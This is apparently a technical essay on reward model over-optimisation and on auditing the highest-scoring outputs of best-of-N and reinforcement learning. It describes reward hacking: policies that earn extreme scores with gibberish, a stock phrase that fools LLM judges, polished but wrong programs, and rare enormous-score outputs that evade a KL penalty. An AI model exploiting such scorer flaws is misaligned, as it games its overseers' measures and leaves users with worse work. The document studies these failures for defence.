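Tulu had no more information about the problem with the note in place of the question than with the answer alone, yet the failure disappeared. The two conditions differed in format. In the answer-only condition, the researchers gave Tulu the answer as if it were the user's message, with no assistant reply. Reward models learn from conversations in which an assistant replies to a user, so this input was unlike their training data. Gui and colleagues call the change of role an important confound and don't attribute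 the failure to the missing question.

The same change of format did not hurt the Skywork model's performance, so the effect depends on the reward model. Tulu also showed no clear fall on the easier GSM8K problems. A developer who puts text in the wrong part of the conversation template could turn a useful reward model into a harmful one without getting an error message.

The Skywork model did almost as well without the question as with it. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern with different reward models for mathematics. A small Llama model answered problems from four benchmarks, and a reward model picked the best of eight answers to each. Accuracy was 24.8% with no selection, 35.2% with normal selection, 32.2% when the reward model was given no question, and 24.0% when it was given the wrong question.

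In this case, removing the question eliminated 3.0 of the 10.4 points gained by selection, or nearly a third. Xu and colleagues nevertheless describe the effect as minor and conclude that reward models mainly score solutions on internal consistency. With a stronger policy and a different reward model, removing the question lowered accuracy only from 66.5% to 66.1%, but selection had gained only about 2 points.

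Reward models can often judge a solution without the question. A worked solution usually repeats the numbers and conditions of the problem, so a reward model can often find an arithmetic mistake from the solution alone. The results with wrong questions show that reward models do use the question when they have one. With a wrong question, every answer is off-topic and could justifiably get a low score. The mismatch seems to hide the smaller differences between a good solution and a bad one, leaving the reward model little better than a random choice.

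## Does an extreme score show that something other than quality produced it?

The wrong programs had unremarkable scores, while the gibberish scored far above GPT-5's average. If very high scores usually came from something other than what produces ordinary good scores, developers could catch bad outputs by watching the scores alone. The table compares the main cases.

| Scorer | Search | Highest-scoring outputs | Was the score a warning? | Did the output look wrong? |
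|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's summary reward model | Reinforcement learning, to 250 nats | A stock complaint | Probably | Yes |
| BLEURT (translation metric) | Training with no KL penalty | A hotel review | No | Yes, next to the source sentence |
| Chat reward models | Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty | Longer answers | No | No |
| Ten reward models, one-word answers | Every token | "Love", "life", "freedom" | It would have been a false alarm | No |
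| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama version | Reinforcement learning outside natural language | Gibberish | Yes | Yes |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen version | The same | Gibberish | Sometimes | Yes |
| Image classifiers | Evolutionary search | Static and patterns | No, real photographs score as high | Yes |
| LLM judges that reply YES or NO | Reinforcement learning with a weak KL penalty | "Thought process:" | No, right answers also get YES | Yes |
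| Six reward models on Python exercises | Best of 32 | Polished wrong programs | No | No, only tests revealed the fault |

The fault was apparent from the output itself more often than from its score. However, the table probably overstates how often a reader can see that something is wrong, because bizarre outputs are the easiest to notice and the most tempting to publish.

### Lucky noise and broken relationships

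Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become unreliable once people optimise for it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways this can happen. Two of them, regressional and extremal Goodhart, have opposite implications for whether the highest-scoring output is still a good choice.

In regressional Goodhart, the score equals quality plus random noise, so the highest score is partly due to noise. If quality and noise are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, an output that scores 3 has an expected quality of 1.5, and one that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2. The highest-scoring output therefore still has the highest expected quality.

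In extremal Goodhart, the search reaches outputs so unusual that the relationship between score and quality no longer holds. *Embedded Agency* (2019) uses the example of choosing basketball players by height. Among ordinary people, taller players tend to be better, although the tallest candidate usually won't be the best (regressional Goodhart). Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record at 2.72 metres, was that tall because of a pituitary disorder, and he needed leg braces to walk. His height had a different cause from most tall people's and didn't make him good at basketball. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and notes that extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate because the relationship can change sharply.

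Manheim and Garrabrant divide extremal Goodhart into two types. In "model insufficiency", the scorer has learned a rule that is nearly right for ordinary outputs, but its errors grow outside that range. OpenAI's over-optimised summaries fit this type where they exaggerate the request for advice that ends many good summaries. In a "change in regime", a different relationship applies to extreme values. They give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds beyond its design limit. A judge that accepts "Thought process:" as a solution seems closer to this second type, since the phrase doesn't exaggerate anything that makes a solution correct.

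The other two types are causal and adversarial Goodhart. Gao and colleagues use answer length as an example of causal Goodhart. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to reward length, but making an answer longer doesn't make it more informative. Gao and colleagues expect causal Goodhart to look much like regressional Goodhart in their measurements. Adversarial Goodhart requires someone to game the score deliberately, as Zheng and colleagues did when they entered one constant reply in chatbot benchmarks.

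These types often occur together, and any of them can produce a very high score. To judge what a high score means, we need to know how common large errors are compared with very high-quality outputs.

### A rare error that takes over the highest scores

Suppose that ordinary outputs have scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that these scores are a fair guide to quality. One output in 1,000 is mis-scored, meaning that its score has nothing to do with its quality. If a mis-scored output exceeds a threshold $t$ with probability $P_m(t)$ and an ordinary one with probability $P_o(t)$, the mis-scored share of everything above the threshold is

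$$\frac{0.001\,P_m(t)}{0.001\,P_m(t) + 0.999\,P_o(t)}$$

The table gives this share for two kinds of mis-scoring, both with normally distributed scores. In the first, the mis-scored outputs have the same mean score as the others but a standard deviation of 3. In the second, they have the same standard deviation as the others but score 1 point higher on average.

| Outputs scoring above | Mis-scored share, standard deviation of 3 | Mis-scored share, shifted up by 1 |
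|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 11% | 1.7% |
| 4 | 74% | 4% |
| 5 | 99% | 10% |

If the scores of mis-scored outputs are widely spread, an output scoring above 2 is almost certainly ordinary, but one scoring above 5 is almost certainly mis-scored. If their scores are only shifted, nine in ten outputs scoring above 5 are ordinary. Mis-scored outputs are then the majority only above a threshold of about 7.3, which fewer than one output in a trillion would exceed.

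The spread matters so much because the tail of a normal distribution falls quickly. A score of 5 is five standard deviations above the mean for an ordinary output, but only 1.7 standard deviations above the mean for a mis-scored output from the wider distribution.

Errors are equally common in both columns, so we can't tell from a scorer's error rate whether to trust its extreme scores. The number of outputs searched also matters, because with the wider errors, a mis-scored output would win best-of-N about 1.4% of the time at N = 64 and about 63% at N = 10,000.

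### Heavy-tailed and light-tailed error

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove general results about when error, rather than quality, produces high scores. They write the score as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is true quality and $X$ is error. The error is heavy-tailed if $e^{ax}P(X > x)$ grows without limit as $x$ increases, for every $a > 0$, so extreme errors are far more common than they would be if their probability fell exponentially. A normal distribution is light-tailed.

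Suppose we keep only outputs that score above some threshold, and then raise the threshold. If the error is heavy-tailed and quality has a much lighter tail, the average quality of the outputs we keep eventually returns to the average for all outputs. The scores increase without limit, but the selection achieves nothing. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of the outputs we keep increases without limit instead. (Both results assume that error and quality are independent.)

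The most likely explanation for a very high score depends on how the reward model's error is distributed. If the error is heavy-tailed, one enormous error is more likely than a combination of high quality and a fairly large error. If it is light-tailed, enormous errors are so rare that high quality has to account for part of the score.

A KL penalty doesn't solve the problem when the tail is heavy. Suppose that scores exceed $t$ with probability $1/t^3$, a heavy tail. A new policy could produce outputs above $t$ a fraction $1/t$ of the time and otherwise behave like the original. Those outputs average $1.5t$, so the policy's average score rises by about 1.5 for any large $t$. If an event had probability $q$ and the new policy raises it to a small probability $\alpha$ that is still much larger than $q$, the KL divergence is approximately

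$$\alpha \log \frac{\alpha}{q}$$

The KL divergence is about 0.09 nats at $t$ = 100 and 0.002 nats at $t$ = 10,000. The policy can therefore get the same gain with almost no KL divergence by very rarely producing outputs with enormous scores. With a light tail, where scores exceed $t$ with probability $e^{-t}$, the same strategy gains about 1 point but requires 0.95 nats at $t$ = 100 and 1.0 at $t$ = 10,000, so making the outputs more extreme doesn't reduce the KL divergence.

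These results show that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. To test whether it could, Kwa and colleagues treated one reward model's score as true quality and added a heavy-tailed error, a bonus based on how often the word "the" appeared. They then trained a language model with 1 billion parameters on the total, with a KL penalty that adjusted itself during training. At first the policy wrote reasonable text that used "the" more than normal. Later its outputs were full of the word, and the proxy score passed a billion. They note that clipping the reward, which limits how large it can get, would have prevented this.

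They also simulated best-of-N with errors that had half the standard deviation of true quality, so most of the variation in scores reflected quality. With normally distributed errors, the quality of the selected output kept improving as N grew to 65,536. With heavy-tailed errors, it peaked at an N of roughly 100 to 1,000 in five of six settings, then started to decline.

### What a high score says about a right-or-wrong answer

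True quality often has a maximum, because an answer can't be more than right. Gui and colleagues analyse this case for best-of-N. Suppose a right answer gets 1 point, a wrong one gets 0, and the reward model adds an independent error with density $p$. Define

$$\psi(t) = -\frac{d}{dt}\log p(t)$$

which measures how quickly errors become less common as they get larger. Among answers with score $s$, the log odds of being right are

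$$\log\frac{P(\text{right}\,|\,s)}{P(\text{wrong}\,|\,s)} = \log\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} + \int_{s-1}^{s}\psi(t)\,dt$$

A right answer needs an error of $s-1$ to reach this score, while a wrong one needs an error of $s$. The integral measures how much rarer the larger error is. The table applies the formula to three error distributions, each with a scale of 1, assuming half of all answers are right. The Laplace distribution has exponential tails, and Student's t with 3 degrees of freedom is heavy-tailed.

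| Score | Right answers, normal error | Right answers, Laplace error | Right answers, Student's t error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 68% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 73% | 60% |
| 50 | nearly 100% | 73% | 52% |

With normal error, a higher score is always better evidence that the answer is right. With Laplace error, the evidence stops improving, because each extra point makes an error rarer by the same factor, whether the error grows from 4 to 5 or from 49 to 50. With Student's t error, the evidence disappears as scores rise, until the highest-scoring answers are no better than answers chosen at random.

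A more accurate reward model delays this decline but doesn't prevent it. In one of Gui and colleagues' simulations with heavy-tailed error, quality peaked at N = 12 when the correlation between score and quality was 0.5, and at N = 32 when it was 0.95. They also prove that adding even a rare heavy-tailed component to a light-tailed error eventually causes the same decline, though at a larger N.

Independent errors like these can make picking the highest scores no better than choosing at random, but they don't make it worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the useless outcome weak Goodhart and the harmful one strong Goodhart, and prove that which one occurs depends on the tail of the discrepancy between the score and the goal. In the Python exercises, the top four programs were worse than average, which is the harmful outcome,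 plausibly because the errors weren't independent of quality.

### When errors depend on quality

Independence means that knowing how good an answer is doesn't help predict the error in its score. Independence would not hold if, for example, a reward model made larger mistakes on wrong answers than on right ones.

Suppose again that half the answers are right and that right answers get 1 extra point. This time, right answers have normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2. Given one right and one wrong answer, this reward model scores the right one higher 67% of the time. But the share of right answers varies with the score as follows:

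| Score | Share of answers that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 69% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 3 | 45% |
| 4 | 14% |
| 5 | 1.5% |

Almost all of the very high scores belong to wrong answers, even though right answers score higher on average and neither error has a heavy tail. Gui and colleagues prove more generally that if errors are normally distributed and their spread depends on quality, the highest scores eventually all come from the quality level with the widest spread. If that is the worst level, best-of-N ends up choosing the worst outputs as N grows. In one of their simulations of this kind, the scorer ranked 83% of pairs correctly, but the quality of the chosen outputs still peaked at N = 32 and then fell.

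A reward model can be right on average at every quality level and still give its highest scores mostly to mediocre outputs. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score is exactly right for outputs with a quality above 1 or below −1. For the mediocre outputs in between, it has a normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. If we select only outputs that score above a threshold, their average quality goes to 0 as the threshold rises, because a very high score comes much more often from a mediocre output with a large error than from an output of exceptional quality.

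The average error can also vary with quality, even if the spread of errors does not. For example, if a reward model overrates long programs, and the wrong programs for some task tend to be longer than the right ones, its errors will favour the wrong programs. This also breaks the independence assumption.

Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that real reward models seem to violate this assumption. They use the violation to explain why Gao and colleagues found over-optimisation even though the reward models Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed. Alternatively, they say, a better search might have found heavy tails in public reward models, or OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors that the public ones don't.

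### Measuring the tail of a real reward model

Of the reward models they tested, Kwa and colleagues examined Starling-RM-7B-alpha most thoroughly. They had no measure of true quality, so they could not measure errors directly and looked at the distribution of scores instead. They argue that light-tailed scores strongly suggest light-tailed errors, because heavy-tailed errors could produce light-tailed scores only if a heavy tail in true quality cancelled them out.

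A Llama chat model generated 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens, each starting with five random tokens. The Starling reward model's scores for these texts were roughly normal, with a longer tail on the low side. Its scores for 30,000 strings of 1,024 random tokens were harder to interpret, because they skewed slightly towards high values and included one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. A smaller reward model, with 1.4 billion parameters, gave roughly normal scores to random strings.

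Random samples are unlikely to contain the rarest scores, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for high-scoring strings directly. They ran 1,000 rounds of a faster version of the token-by-token algorithm that Christian and colleagues applied to the "greatest thing" question. The top string scored about 2.24 and had a log probability of about −1,340 under the Llama model.

To see whether a policy could raise its average score by producing this string, they considered one that produces it 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like Llama. The formula for a rare event gives a KL divergence of 0.01 × (log 0.01 + 1,339.7), or 13.35 nats. The paper states that the average score would rise by 0.0257, but the printed calculation, 0.01 × (2.2377 − 0.3329), equals 0.019. The stated figure would be correct if Llama's average score were −0.3329, so the paper may have dropped a minus sign.

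With either figure, the string uses KL divergence very inefficiently. If scores are normally distributed, raising their average by $\delta$ standard deviations requires $\delta^2/2$ nats, so 13.35 nats could raise it by about five standard deviations. The search therefore found nothing like the enormous scores at low KL divergence that catastrophic Goodhart requires.

This is fairly good evidence about text that Llama might plausibly write, but weaker about the far tail. In the example with one mis-scored output in 1,000 and a standard deviation of 3, a sample of 16,000 would contain only about two outputs above 4, and most samples would contain at most one above 5. A researcher could easily mistake that distribution for a normal one. The token search could also have stopped too soon. Zhang and colleagues used longer strings and reinforcement learning, and found scores far outside the usual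 range on different reward models. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that stronger optimisation might give a different answer.

A light-tailed score distribution also doesn't guarantee that the highest-scoring answers are good. Starling-7B did worst of the 13 reward models that Gui and colleagues compared on the Python exercises. It scored the wrong program higher in most pairs, which is enough to explain the result without a heavy tail. Its scores may still have a heavier tail on code, since the two studies scored different kinds of text.

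### Extreme scores for good answers, ordinary scores for bad ones

If an extreme score showed that something other than quality had produced it, bad top-scoring outputs should have extreme scores and good ones shouldn't.

On the Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2, the gibberish scored above the usual range, so a developer who knew that range would have had good reason to look at anything above +40. On the Qwen version, the scores of gibberish and good answers overlapped.

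An extreme score can reflect extreme quality, as it does in the one-word answers. "LOVE" scored seven standard deviations above the average token, but most tokens are word fragments, code or unrelated words, so a sensible answer like "LOVE" really is far better than average.

Whether a score is extreme depends on which outputs it is compared with. "Love" has an exceptional score among all 256,000 tokens in the vocabulary, but probably a normal one among the answers a chat model would give. For a deployed system, the useful comparison is with other outputs from the same policy for the same prompt.

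Even this comparison would not identify the incorrect programs. Any set of 32 programs has a top four, and with normally distributed scores, the highest of the 32 would be about two standard deviations above average. Choosing the highest score produces this gap whether or not the program works. Scores with a maximum are even less informative, because good and bad answers can both reach it.

Gui and colleagues tested directly whether the spread of the top scores could predict failure. For each of their 65 combinations of reward model and task, they split the prompts into two halves, used one half to choose a limit on N, and checked whether the limit improved correctness on the other half. They then swapped the halves, which gave 130 tests in total. The limit clearly helped in nine tests, eight on the Python exercises and one on graduate-level science.

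They used AUC to measure how well the spread of the top scores identified these nine cases. AUC is the probability that the spread would rank a randomly chosen failure as riskier than a randomly chosen case without one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect predictor gives 1. The spread had an AUC of 0.355, with a 95% interval from 0.133 to 0.589. The interval includes 0.5, so we can't conclude from the low AUC that a wide spread is a sign of safety. But the spread did much worse than two measures that used the correctness of the answers, which both had AUCs above 0.97.

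Scores alone can't show whether something other than quality produced an extreme score, because that depends on how common right answers are at that score compared with wrong ones. If we swapped the labels "right" and "wrong" on every answer, the distribution of scores would stay the same, but a reward model whose top answers were all right would become one whose top answers were all wrong. The shape of the distribution can therefore help only when combined with an assumption about how errors behave.

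*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) makes such an assumption and argues that the shape of the score distribution should determine how cautiously a system selects answers. For each prompt, its method estimates the shape of the upper tail without correctness labels. It selects much like best-of-N when the tail is light and gives less weight to the highest scores when the tail is heavy. The paper reports better results than methods that are always bold or always cautious on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences.

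However, they use "heavy tail" differently from Kwa and colleagues. They rescale scores to lie between 0 and 1, and call the tail heavy when many answers score close to the maximum. In their model, the probability that an answer scores within $u$ of the maximum is $u^{1/\kappa}$, where a larger $\kappa$ means a heavier tail. With $\kappa$ = 4, about 32% of answers are within 0.01 of the maximum, while with $\kappa$ = 0.25, only one in 100 million is. Kwa and colleagues use the term for a distribution in which a few answers have enormous scores.

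Their results don't directly contradict the AUC of 0.355. A rule for how cautiously to select answers can improve the average result without identifying which reward models fail on which tasks. Gui and colleagues also couldn't run Hsu and colleagues' method on the same answers, because the method needs a fixed maximum score and their data lacked one.

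## How to audit the top of the score range

An audit needs labels of true quality, because the shape of a score distribution doesn't show whether the highest-scoring answers are good. It also needs answers from the system that the developer plans to deploy, because the same reward model can help one policy and hurt another. Gui and colleagues used tests and answer keys to check answers. The procedure here extends theirs to answers that people have to judge.

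### The procedure

1. Fix the policy, the prompts and the largest N that the system will use. The policy includes its sampling settings, such as temperature, because they change which answers it gives. The prompts should resemble those the system will receive.
2. Draw at least N answers to each prompt and score them all. One such pool is enough to calculate what best-of-N would return at every smaller N.
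3. Rank the answers within each prompt, because scores on different prompts usually aren't comparable. Give tied answers their average quality. In the data Gui and colleagues used, a typical combination of reward model and task had tied scores on 73% of prompts, but a tie affected which answers made the top four on only 7%.
4. Label the top answers and a random sample from the same pool, in mixed order and with the scores hidden. The random sample shows how good the answers are without selection. If a test or an answer key can do the labelling, label the whole pool.
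5. Calculate the top-score excess (the average quality of the top answers minus that of all answers to the same prompt). To get a confidence interval, resample whole prompts, because answers to one prompt tend to succeed or fail together.
6. Read the bad top answers and classify what is wrong with them. Then look for the same features in the good top answers, since a feature that is equally common in both explains nothing. Read some answers in batches, because a stock opening looks normal in a single answer.
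7. Repeat the audit on new prompts, and separately for each policy. A limit on N that looks best on one set of prompts may owe that to luck, and an average over several policies can hide one that does badly.

A token-by-token search for high-scoring strings is a useful additional stress test, but it can't replace any of these steps because the policy may never generate the strings the search finds.

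### How many answers to label

Some faults, such as gibberish or an empty answer, are serious enough that a developer will want to know how common they are, whatever the average quality. Suppose a share $p$ of the top answers has such a fault. The chance that $n$ independently chosen top answers include no faulty one is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still consistent, at 95% confidence, with finding nothing:

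$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If none of 300 sampled answers is bad, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of bad answers is 0.99%. If 3 of the 300 are bad, the bound is about 2.6%. With no bad answers, a sample of 100 gives a bound of about 3%, and a bound of 0.1% requires a sample of about 3,000.

The 300 answers should come from 300 different prompts. If they are instead the top four answers to each of 75 prompts, a fault that depends on the prompt may appear in all four answers or in none. In that case the audit has only 75 independent observations, and the bound rises to 3.9%.

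Top-score excess needs a different calculation. If half of the 32 answers to each prompt are right and the scores are unrelated to correctness, the excess of the top four varies between prompts with a standard deviation of about 24 points. With 500 prompts, the 95% interval is about ±2.1 points, and narrowing it to ±1 point would take about 2,200 prompts. Labelling only the top four and four others chosen at random reduces the number of labels for 500 prompts from 16,000 to 4,000, but widens the interval to ±3.1 points.

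By this estimate, the −1.4-point excess of the reward model Eurus on about 500 Python exercises is too small to be conclusive. The clearer evidence against Eurus is its loss of correctness between N = 2 and N = 32.

### Flaws that appear only at a larger N

Suppose that a fault affects only the highest-scoring fraction $f$ of the answers a policy might give. Best-of-N returns one of these answers with probability

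$$1 - (1-f)^N$$

which is about $Nf$ while that product is small. If $f$ is 0.1%, the probability is 3% at N = 32, 10% at N = 100 and 63% at N = 1,000. The fault therefore has little effect on average quality until N is near $1/f$.

A clean audit at one N can be consistent with a high failure rate at another. Suppose that best-of-32 returns 300 good answers to 300 prompts. A fault in the top 0.03% of answers to every prompt would still be consistent with that result, at the same 95% confidence. The table shows how often such a fault would appear if the developer then raised N:

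| N in use | Bad answers returned |
|---|---|
| 32 | 1% |
| 64 | 2% |
| 320 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 27% |
| 10,000 | 96% |

Gui and colleagues prove that this problem remains however large the pool is. They consider a reward model that mis-scores a tiny share $\pi$ of answers, with heavy-tailed errors. The mis-scoring can change which answer best-of-N returns only if at least one of the N answers is mis-scored, which has a probability of at most $N\pi$. If $\pi$ is small enough, the results with and without mis-scoring are almost identical at every N the pool can test. At a large enough N, however, best-of-N selects mis-scored answers, and quality falls back to that of a random answer. In one of their simulations, with errors from a Student's t distribution with 30 degrees of freedom, quality was still rising at N = 512, although the theory shows that it must eventually fall.

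Any prediction about a larger N therefore depends on an assumption about the scores. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, assume that right and wrong answers each have normally distributed scores, with means $\mu_c$ and $\mu_w$ and standard deviations $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_w$. The highest of $n$ normal scores is roughly $\mu + \sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers have the wider spread, the best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at about

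$$N^* = e^{g^2/2}, \quad \text{where } g = \frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}$$

Suppose the means are 1 point apart and right answers have a standard deviation of 1. The crossover is at about N = 260 if wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.3, and at about N = 270,000 if it is 1.2. A small error in measuring the spread can therefore change the estimated crossover a thousandfold, so the formula is more useful as a warning than as a way to choose N.

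Yano and colleagues used six recent reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs, mostly in mathematics and programming. Right answers had higher scores on average, but the scores of wrong answers often had a wider spread. This is consistent with the finding that drops in quality are rare outside code, because that finding only covers N up to 32 on most tasks and 256 on mathematics, and many crossovers could occur at larger N.

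They also propose a version that needs no labels. It fits two overlapping normal distributions to the scores, treats the one with the higher mean as the right answers, and stops drawing samples when N reaches the estimated crossover. With one reward model, this improved accuracy on problems where ordinary best-of-N got worse, and it used fewer samples. It would give misleading results for the reward models that ranked Python programs backwards, because the wrong programs tended to have the higher scores, and checking for that requires labels.

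### How well the audit predicts harm

Gui and colleagues found that a limit on N clearly helped in nine of 130 tests. The spread of the top scores didn't predict which nine. Top-score excess and ranking accuracy (the share of right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher), which both use correctness labels, predicted them well.

| Measure | AUC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Top-score excess | 0.983 | 0.825 |
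| Ranking accuracy | 0.972 | 0.747 |
| Random guessing | 0.5 | 0.069 |

Average precision is stricter than AUC when failures are rare, because it drops quickly if harmless cases rank among the riskiest.

The data don't show that top-score excess predicts better than ranking accuracy. The 95% interval for the difference in AUC runs from −0.003 to 0.042, and the interval for the difference in average precision also includes zero. Excess based on the top two answers instead of the top four had an AUC of 0.972, the same as ranking accuracy. Neither measure predicted the size of the improvement well, as both had rank correlations of about 0.25 with it.

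Top-score excess can in principle find failures that ranking accuracy misses, and it does so in simulations where a scorer ranks 83% of pairs correctly but still fails at large N. In the real data, however, the reward models with a negative excess also ranked pairs poorly, so a developer who had calculated ranking accuracy would already have been suspicious. The excess also indicates where in the ranking the answers get worse, and so which values of N are risky.

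Because both measures came from the same labelled pools of answers, the result supports calculating ranking accuracy on the policy's own answers to the task, but not relying on a reward model's public leaderboard position.

### Editing answers to test an explanation

An auditor can read the top answers for possible reasons they score high, then edit the answers to test those reasons. If many open with the same phrase, the auditor can delete it, score the answers again and check whether they still outscore the others. Earlier studies mostly edited ordinary chat answers, but the same method works on the top-scoring ones.

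Even when an edit test finds no bias towards a feature, selecting answers by score can still favour that feature. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) examines a reward model that had learned to favour answers containing the keyword "AI". GPT-4.1-mini answered 1,000 prompts with and without the keyword, and this reward model scored the version with it higher 76.9% of the time. Four reward models from other sources more often scored the version without it higher. Yet in best-of-N sampling, these four scored the biased answers higher. This could happen if the policy's answers that mention AI are also better in other ways. The reward models would then have no bias towards the keyword, but selecting answers by their scores would still make it more common.

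Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, tested whether editing either of two answers to a prompt would reverse the order of their scores. They had GPT-4o make the higher-scoring answer worse, and the lower-scoring one better, on each of 15 attributes such as correctness, harmlessness and verbosity. At least one edit to each answer reversed the order in 69% of comparisons from a harmlessness dataset and 80% from a helpfulness dataset. With rewrites that had no target attribute, the rates were 22% and 21%. On a third dataset, with answers of about 800 words, the rates were 33% with target attributes and 4% without.

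One reward model correctly gave a higher score to an answer that avoided helping a user bet on dog fights. But the answer's score rose when GPT-4o made it disrespectful to the user, and also when GPT-4o added incorrect information. Two reward models with 8 billion parameters also gave higher scores to some disrespectful edits.

This method depends on a list of attributes chosen in advance, so it would be unlikely to find something like "thoghtwise". *RewardExplainer* (2026) instead generates possible explanations for each pair of answers, tests the explanations using edited answers, and discards the ones that fail. From 50 pairs scored by one reward model, it identified six possible biases, including redundant elaboration, prestigious language and uncertainty expressed in numbers. Fifty pairs are enough to suggest what to test, but not to show how much any of these biases affects the highest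 scores.

Running a regression takes less work than editing. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 Turbo to label 19 features in a public preference dataset, then estimated how much each one added to a reward model's score. With the other features held constant, harmless text scored 2.09 points higher than harmful text. It scored 0.85 points lower under an earlier version of the reward model that hadn't been trained on this dataset. Their regression includes a separate constant for each prompt, which removes the arbitrary amount a reward model can add to all answers to that prompt. The regression can't separate the effect of a labeled feature from that of an unlabeled one that tends to occur with it, so an important result still needs an edit test.

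### Features inside the reward model

A reward model turns an answer into thousands of internal numbers, called activations, before it outputs a score. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild those activations from a large set of features, with only a few active at a time. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can recognize, such as an apology. Researchers can read the texts that activate a feature most strongly, then switch that feature off to see how the score changes.

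*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds an autoencoder into the reward model, so that each score comes from a few readable features. *SAFER* (2025) applies an autoencoder to an existing reward model and keeps the features rated most relevant to safety. It tests whether these features matter by using them to choose which training data to corrupt or clean.

Reading high-scoring answers may work just as well as using an autoencoder. A developer could notice that many of them say "thank you", add the phrase to other answers and see whether the scores rise. A developer also doesn't need an autoencoder to find that a reward model favours long answers.

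The best argument for using an autoencoder is that its features can show what an edit changed. For example, shortening an answer might also remove its final full stop, which a change in a punctuation feature would reveal. Features may also suggest explanations that a reader wouldn't think of. These advantages are plausible, but showing that they matter would require a direct comparison between two teams that spend the same time on the same reward model, one with an autoencoder and one without. Reading is already part of the audit and takes little effort, so it makes sense to try it first and use an autoencoder on what remains unexplained.

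### Written rubrics that imitate a reward model

OpenAI has tried to describe a reward model's preferences in plain language. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to search for a written rubric that makes an LLM judge agree with the reward model. One model proposes rubrics, and the judge uses each rubric to compare pairs of answers. A rubric earns more reward when it brings the judge's predicted preferences closer to the reward model's. The prompt for the next round includes the results of earlier attempts.

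They applied this to reward models trained on preferences from two groups, one similar to ordinary ChatGPT users and the other made up of experts who knew OpenAI's policies better. The rubric for the first group rewarded a confident tone, acceptance of the user's premise, and concrete results "even if minor inaccuracies" were present. The rubric for the experts mainly rewarded accuracy, short refusals and doing exactly what the user asked. The two groups also saw different prompts and answers, so not all of the difference comes from their preferences.

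Another rubric, for a reward model that compares web pages, gave more weight to layout and typography than to whether the page worked. In one example, the reward model gave the higher score to a better-looking page with broken buttons. This resembles the problem of polished programs that don't work, and here a developer can check the preference because the rubric describes it in words.

For the first group, the best rubrics agreed with the reward model on about 76% of new pairs. Rubrics trained directly on users' choices reached about 64%, probably because individual choices are noisier than the reward model's scores. Agreement on ordinary pairs is weak evidence of how well a rubric describes the highest-scoring answers, since a rubric could match the reward model well on average and still miss a bonus for an odd string. Sodhi and colleagues also note that one rubric may be too coarse for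 a varied set of tasks, and that it is unclear whether editing a rubric reliably changes how a policy trained on it behaves.

An auditor could use such a rubric to predict how the reward model ranks the top answers, then read the answers where the prediction is furthest off. Those answers are the most likely to have high scores for reasons the rubric doesn't cover.

### Outliers and disagreement between scorers

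Two automatic checks can help choose which answers to label. One flags answers that produce unusual activations inside a reward model, and the other flags answers that a second scorer ranks much lower.

Miao, Zhang and colleagues, in *InfoRM*, trained a reward model to compress each answer into a description that keeps mainly the information needed to predict preferences. When they trained policies with reinforcement learning, over-optimised answers mostly appeared far from the original policy's answers in this compressed space. To measure the change, they sort the trained policy's answers into clusters $C_i$ and find the distance $d_i$ from the centre of each cluster to the nearest answer by the original policy. Their index is

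$$\text{CSI} = \sum_i |C_i|\,d_i$$

where $|C_i|$ is the number of answers in the cluster. If 100 answers form one cluster at a distance of 0.5, the index is 50. If ten of them move to a new cluster at a distance of 8, it becomes 90 × 0.5 + 10 × 8, or 125. In one training run against a standard reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high.

The outliers matched answers that GPT-4 had classed as over-optimised, using guidelines that covered excessive caution, missing the user's intent and meaningless repetition. This shows that the index detects faults GPT-4 can recognise. Activations in ordinary reward models didn't show the same pattern, but a developer can run InfoRM as a monitor alongside another reward model. Miao and colleagues say that detection lags somewhat behind over-optimisation. An outlier is also just an unusual answer, which may be good, and a wrong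 program that resembles thousands of right ones may not be an outlier.

A second scorer is easier to add. Reward models use different scales, so the auditor should compare each answer's rank within its prompt. Suppose 5% of the winning answers are bad, and the auditor flags winners that the second scorer ranks low. If this flags 80% of the bad answers and 10% of the good ones, it flags 13.5% of the winners, and about 30% of those are bad, six times the overall rate. If the second scorer shares the first one's flaw and only 10% of the bad answers are flagged, the flagged answers are no more likely to be bad than the rest. The auditor should therefore also label a random sample of unflagged answers to find out which case applies.

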